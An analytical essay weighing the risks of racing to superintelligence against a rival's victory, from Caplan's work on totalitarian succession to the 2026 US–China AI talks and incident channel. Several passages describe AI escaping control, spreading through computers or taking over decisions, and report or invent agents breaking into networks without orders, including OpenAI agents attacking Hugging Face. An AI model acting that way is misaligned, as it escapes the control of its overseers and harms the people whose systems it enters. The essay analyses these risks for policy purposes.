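Before modern AI existed, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) examined lasting tyranny in *The totalitarian threat* by looking at how totalitarian regimes had ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became much less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors no longer wanted to govern the same way. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that succession is the key to how long such a regime lasts. A regime could try to raise loyal successors by shutting out the rest of the world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its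 rivals. If it stays open enough to keep up, future leaders will see that people live differently elsewhere.

Caplan therefore thought the greatest technological danger was anything that helped solve the problem of succession, and the greatest political danger was movement towards world government, because a world government would have no rivals to fall behind and its people would see no other way of life. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand (Econlib, 2008), though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

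AI might solve a regime's problem of succession. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 report on AGI and lock-in that AI could preserve a ruler's goals for millions of years or longer. A written constitution can't do that, because later readers interpret it differently, but a digital system can keep exact copies of itself and use them to correct errors. If the founders' wishes were unclear in a new situation, the regime could start up an AI that understood what they wanted and ask it. Other AI systems could carry out the answer and check one another for drift from the founders' goals. If the regime also had overwhelming military power, neither a rebellion nor a foreign army could remove it.

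They argued that such a regime would be technically possible, not that anyone was likely to build one. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* makes the argument more urgent. It puts the chance that AI will start rapidly improving itself within ten years at more than one in three, and predicts that several new ways of making a political order permanent will follow in quick succession. One reader asked what would happen if several of these immortal institutions had different values. They might threaten or change one another, as countries do now.

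*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a critical response to the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. That may be true, but a billion years of tyranny would still be worth worrying about. The more practical criticism is that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while, so that no single set of values takes over too early. Caplan would see a danger that a power strong enough to prevent lock-in might also be strong enough to cause it.

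Lock-in by a rival requires the rival to win a decisive advantage, which is uncertain, and then to keep control of its AI for centuries. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nearly impossible to control should therefore think permanent Chinese rule unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China has a 40% chance of keeping control if it finishes first, and a 25% chance of establishing a permanent tyranny if it keeps control. The chance of permanent tyranny after a Chinese victory is then 10%, while the chance of lost control is 60%. The two outcomes can't both be nearly certain, though people who fear both sometimes treat them that way.

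### How bad a Chinese victory would be

People who disagree about a Chinese victory often imagine different futures. Some imagine the Chinese Communist Party ruling every country permanently, while others imagine China as the richest and most powerful country, with most other countries still governing themselves. A person could consistently give the first future a v close to 0 and the second a v of 0.7.

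The case for a low v begins with what the party has done to people who can't vote it out. It has held large numbers of Uyghurs in camps and suppressed the opposition in Hong Kong. With obedient AI and a decisive military advantage, it could do the same in countries now beyond its reach, and people who lost their freedom might never be able to get it back. That risk is enough to support Amodei's claim that authoritarian states must not build AI first, even without assuming that China would kill everyone.

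One reason for a higher v is that hardly anyone thinks it would be better if the 1.4 billion people who already live under the party were all dead, even though many of them lack freedoms they want. The party has also changed course after terrible mistakes. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, and after he died in 1976, his successors abandoned much of what he stood for. People who survive a bad government may eventually get a better one, which is not possible after extinction.

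A believer in lock-in can reply that this recovery depended on Mao's death, and that his successors might not have been free to change course if he had left behind an AI that enforced his wishes. I know of no way to settle this from history, since no ruler has had such an AI.

The value of v also depends on who is judging. A Uyghur or a Taiwanese voter has much more to lose from a Chinese victory than a farmer in Brazil, who might expect about the same from either superpower and mainly want the winner to keep control of its AI. A victory by one's own country should also score less than 1 if its government might turn the AI on its citizens. If a victory at home had a 20% chance of turning out as badly as a rival's, the threshold in the first example would fall from 0.09 to about 0.07.

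### Better dead than Red

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued over a similar comparison in the American magazine The New Leader in 1958, when hydrogen bombs had made it plausible that a war could kill everyone. Russell wanted both sides to disarm. But if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable proposal, he thought the West should give up its nuclear weapons anyway, even if this led to communist rule over the whole world. He detested communism, but he thought a tyranny could soften or end, whereas extinction would be permanent.

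Russell had earlier been less willing to give way. In the late 1940s, when only America had the bomb, he suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. Soviet rule looked no better to him ten years later, but a war had become much more dangerous. In terms of the example, v had stayed about the same, but racing risked more harm.

Hook, an American philosopher and a determined anti-communist, believed that people who put survival first would eventually betray everything else they cared about. He also believed the West could avoid both surrender and extinction, because the Soviet Union would probably not attack if the West showed it was willing to fight. Announcing that it would rather surrender, he thought, would only invite threats.

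The German philosopher Karl Jaspers published a book on the atom bomb in the same year. He thought totalitarian rule could destroy what made life worth living, and he considered this as grave a danger as the bomb's threat to life itself. He would not agree in advance that survival must always come first. His view therefore implies a v closer to 0 than Russell's does, while Hook's argument depended more on the probabilities.

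Hook could point out that the Soviet Union collapsed without a nuclear war or a Western surrender, but the world may have been lucky. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run, and they complain that governments now behave as if it will work forever. They fear that an early success in aligning AGI could make people complacent in the same way.

They also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison of the AI race with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The comparison fits people who would rather risk extinction than lose to a rival. Hook's argument about deterrence is harder to apply to AI. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades in the hope of never using them, mainly to frighten the other side. A country that races to superintelligence intends to build it, and may lose control as soon as it succeeds. Threatening to race might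 persuade a rival to negotiate, but racing brings the loss of control closer.

### Losing control without dying out

Loss of control would not always mean extinction, though the first example gave it a score of 0 on that assumption. An AI could escape and spread through the world's computers, forcing people to live without the internet for years. It could also take over most important decisions and leave people comfortable but powerless.

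An AI could cause human extinction even if it isn't hostile to people. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. A superintelligence might similarly use up resources that people need to live. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is morally right. Rendall and colleagues answer that this is disputed, and that an AI might know what is right without caring about it.

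Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all losses of control lead to extinction and the other half to futures worth 0.4. Losing control is then worth 0.2 on average, and the threshold for racing rises from 0.09 to about 0.27. Opponents of racing therefore overstate their case if they count every loss of control as extinction. But supporters need to give reasons for assuming both that a loss of control would be mild and that a rival's victory would be permanent.

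### Whether tyranny could be worse than extinction

Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to its rival's success. Some people think a permanent tyranny could be that bad. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, describes a perpetual dystopia as equal to extinction in badness, or possibly worse. The philosopher Toby Ord counts both extinction and an enforced dystopia from which humanity can never recover as existential catastrophes.

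If a regime kept billions of people in misery for millions of years, with no chance of escape, it might have been better if none of them had been born. In the example, such a future would have a negative v, which changes the result. If v is −1, holding back scores 0 because the good and bad outcomes cancel out, while racing scores more than 0 unless it is certain to end in lost control. A government that believed v was −1 would race even if it had a 99% chance of losing control.

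With a conclusion that extreme, the government should check its value for v very carefully. For v to be −1, the average future under the rival, not just the worst one, would have to be as far below extinction as a good future is above it. Suppose a rival's victory has a 10% chance of leading to the worst kind of tyranny, worth −1, a 30% chance of a lasting but tolerable dictatorship, worth 0.4, and a 60% chance of a world in which the rival is dominant but most countries govern themselves, worth 0.7. The average is 0.44, far above the 0.09 at which racing becomes the better choice. If the other two outcomes stayed in the same proportion to each other, the chance of the worst tyranny would have to be about 32% to bring the average down to 0.09.

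It is also hard to say why a tyranny with superintelligent AI would keep most people in misery. Past tyrants starved and terrorised people partly to make them work and partly to stop them from rebelling. A regime with obedient machines would need neither their work nor their fear, and it could easily make them comfortable. It could also be as cruel as it liked, since nobody could stop it. Which is more likely would depend on what its rulers wanted.

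Jaspers thought a person could reasonably give up their life rather than live without freedom. But a government that risks extinction to stop a rival from winning makes that choice for everyone, including the rival's own citizens, most of whom would probably rather keep living under their government than die to prevent its victory.

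## Whether governments with different values can agree on control

A government can negotiate AI safety with a rival only if it defines safety as something the rival could also want. The United States will never get China to agree that America should win the AI race, but it might get China to agree that neither country should build AI that nobody can stop. Both governments can want people to be able to control AI, whoever builds it, while disagreeing about elections, Taiwan and almost everything else.

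Suppose each government in the invented race scores a rival's victory at 0.5, halfway between lost control and its own victory. Each has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the winner has a 40% chance of losing control of its AI.

| Situation | America's average score | China's average score |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| America's chance of finishing first rises to 80% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
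| The winner's chance of losing control falls to 10% instead | 0.675 | 0.675 |

America and China both gain when the chance of losing control falls, whereas a rise in America's chance of finishing first helps America exactly as much as it hurts China. Both would gain even if each thought the other's victory was as bad as losing control, since both scores would then rise from 0.30 to 0.45. The two governments can share this interest without liking each other, as long as each believes its own developers might fail.

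### From Lima to Shenzhen

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (War on the Rocks, 2026). They could agree on this without approving of each other's governments, because neither would gain if a machine started a nuclear war by mistake.

But the agreement covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI that helps with early warning could produce false evidence of an attack, and a president who believed it might order a launch, although a human would still have made the decision. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries.

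Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that Trump's administration calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

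The White House said the two leaders had agreed on this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, and continued to write "AI". The choice of word could matter in a binding agreement. Superintelligence in the usual sense doesn't exist yet, so a lawyer could argue that a pledge about it doesn't cover any weapon either army has now.

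On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the US and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to use their dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

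A good testing method would make China more likely to keep control of its own AI. America therefore gains from sharing one only if the method doesn't help Chinese developers build faster and America would rather face a Chinese AI that obeys Beijing than one that obeys nobody. Someone who thinks the only danger is Chinese success would have no reason to share it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that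 Xi said more broadly that AI should always remain under human control.

Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference that Friday, which gives Bessent's account some support. But the public knows of the agreement mainly from a television interview, so either government could easily deny or reinterpret it.

Bessent's wording also varied within the interview, from "any military decisions" at first to "no major military operation" later. When a ship's defences have only seconds to shoot down a missile, the first wording would still require a person to take part, while the second might not.

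### What human control means to each government

"Human control" can mean that people can direct and stop a machine, or that a government controls the companies that build AI and the citizens who use it. War on the Rocks observes that China considers AI a matter of "regime and party security" as well as international security, which fits China's rules on what chatbots may say about politics.

Even the translations of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen differ. Global Times reports that he warned about "safety risks", while Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying "security risks". The Chinese word was probably *anquan*, which means both. An English reader might think the first version refers to accidents and the second to threats to the state.

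Some Chinese statements seem to be about risks from AI itself. A speech published by Fudan University quotes Xi on AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks", and the intrinsic risks presumably include faults in the systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), a US official said Xi's September call for human control reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. But during the same visit, Xi proposed jointly guarding against "misuse or malicious use", which is a problem of controlling people.

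American officials use both meanings too. Bessent's phrase about human judgment is about controlling the machine. But before the September summit, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. The department can prosecute a company whose AI breaks the law, but it can't give the company's engineers a way to stop that AI.

The incident channel should force the two governments to be more specific, because someone has to decide what to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough. Some invented ones show where the two governments' interests meet:

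| Incident | What went wrong | Who would want to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers without orders | Nobody controlled the agent | Both |
| A navy's AI escalates a skirmish that its commanders were trying to end | Nobody controlled the AI | Both |
| A gang uses a Chinese model to rob banks in both countries | The model obeyed criminals | Both |
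| A Chinese chatbot tells its users about a banned protest | The party lost control of information | Beijing |
| An army's AI plans a blockade exactly as ordered | Nothing, from the army's point of view | The country facing the blockade |

The shared words cover an aim that both governments have, but they also cover a Chinese aim that most Americans would reject. The chatbot is an awkward case because it has escaped its developer's control by telling the truth. A definition of "incident" that included every AI acting against its developer's wishes would therefore make the United States a partner in censorship. A better definition would also require harm, for instance by covering only AI that enters other people's computers without permission or causes physical damage.

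### Promises that nobody can check

The September agreements include no way to enforce them or to verify that either side is complying. War on the Rocks therefore doesn't count them as arms control, and it thinks real arms control is unlikely soon. AI has civilian as well as military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect, and neither country wants to reveal what its systems can do.

The pledge Bessent described would be especially hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but not the software setting that makes a drone wait for permission to fire. Inspectors could check the setting, but an operator could change it an hour after they left. To detect such changes, they would need continuous access to the software an army uses to command its weapons, and an army would be extremely reluctant to give a rival that access.

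A promise needs more verification when it is more tempting to break. Neither side has much to gain from letting AI launch nuclear weapons by itself, so the Lima agreement may hold fairly well without inspectors. Waiting for human approval in an ordinary battle gives the enemy time, so a promise to wait is more tempting to break. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd.

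An army could also keep the promise without keeping much control. If an AI system proposes 200 targets an hour and one officer has to approve each of them, the officer has 18 seconds per target and will probably approve nearly all of them. Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless there are clear rules on which decisions must remain with people.

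Domestic law could make a country's promise a little easier to believe. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military, but Congress hasn't passed them. A public law would let China see what American officers are supposed to do, and courts or journalists might reveal whether they do it. Outsiders would have a harder time checking whether Chinese officers followed a similar law.

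Neither government has promised to slow AI development, which is the promise that would be most tempting to break. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Afterwards he said America would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led by a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

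Beijing didn't want to slow down either. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give America the advantage. Trump had called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage. Both suspicions make sense if only one country would slow down, and each government assumed it would be its own. A limit on both countries would remove that worry only if each could check that the other was complying.

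Sceptics can also point out that offers to cooperate on safety may be bargaining tools. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* said it was very important for China to prevent further controls. Beijing might offer to cooperate on AI safety in return for chips, and Washington might use an exchange on testing to find out how capable Chinese models are.

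The sceptics' best point is about superintelligence. If the main danger is that somebody will build it before anyone can control it, nothing the two governments agreed in 2026 would prevent that, though either could use the incident channel to tell the other after it happened.

### What a narrow common interest can support

Most supporters of the talks don't claim to solve that problem. War on the Rocks compares the dialogue and the incident channel to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that helped rivals understand each other. The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about communism when they set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations.

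Suppose an American company's agent gets into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia, and it looks like preparation for an attack. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* warns that people may mistake a failure for intent, and that AI works so fast that they have little time to find out which it was. An American official could use the channel to explain that the agent was out of control and tell the Chinese engineers how to block it. This would reduce both the damage to China and the risk that China retaliates for an attack America never ordered.

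The official can only make this call if he knows about the agent, so the channel depends on companies finding such problems and reporting them to their governments quickly. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Chinese side also has to believe him. A government that had ordered the attack could also blame a rogue AI, so he would need evidence, such as the agent's records. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

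In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations. They would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda, which would make it harder for either side to trade safety for chips. They also want each delegation to include senior officials and technical experts, partly because talks in Geneva stalled in 2024.

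Unofficial talks have already addressed some of this question. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes exercises in which Chinese and American experts worked through scenarios about AI systems that behave inconsistently. These scenarios are closer to the problem of control than most of what the two countries' leaders have said in public.

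Cold War experience also shows that such measures guarantee little. In 2016, Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, but a hotline can't make anyone heed a warning. In 2023, Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under a similar arrangement in Europe. Confidence-building measures work best when both sides want to avoid the same accident, and they do little to stop a government that acts deliberately.

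### Rivalry and talks side by side

Much of the common ground so far concerns other people. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported in May that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. In China Daily, a commentator named Teng suggests limiting cooperation to shared risks, and his examples include cybercrime and attacks by such groups. Work on these dangers would be useful, but a government can do it without ever doubting that its own AI is safe. (Teng also lists safety testing of models, which is harder to do without such doubts.)

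Bessent's statements show that talks and rivalry can coexist. On 8 September he was still saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he was discussing an incident channel with Chinese officials.

In his CNBC interview of 20 November, Bessent announced an agreement on human control but still judged AI by its allegiance. He blamed Chinese models for "any SI-based attack that you see" and said the best defence was for American labs to stay ahead, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

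He kept the two subjects apart by saying that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Xiao also recommends managing risks separately from the competition over capabilities, which may work for weapons. It works less well for the companies that develop the most advanced AI, because rushing to stay ahead can make them more likely to lose control of it.

Trump's position in November was also mixed. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Xi said in Washington that competition should stay within bounds and resemble "a race of catching up with one another", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development*. His language was friendlier, but he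 didn't propose that anyone slow down.

The talks have mostly not stopped officials from treating an AI's national allegiance as a substitute for control. The best evidence that this view is weakening is that America proposed the incident channel. If American officials believed that only Chinese AI could escape human control, they would want to receive warnings but have no reason to promise any. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods likewise makes sense only if American models need testing too.

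It would be much stronger evidence if an American official used the channel to tell Beijing that an American company had lost control of its AI. A smaller step would be to put the Shenzhen agreement in writing, with a list of the decisions that people must make. Trump and Xi were due to have a chance to do that at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
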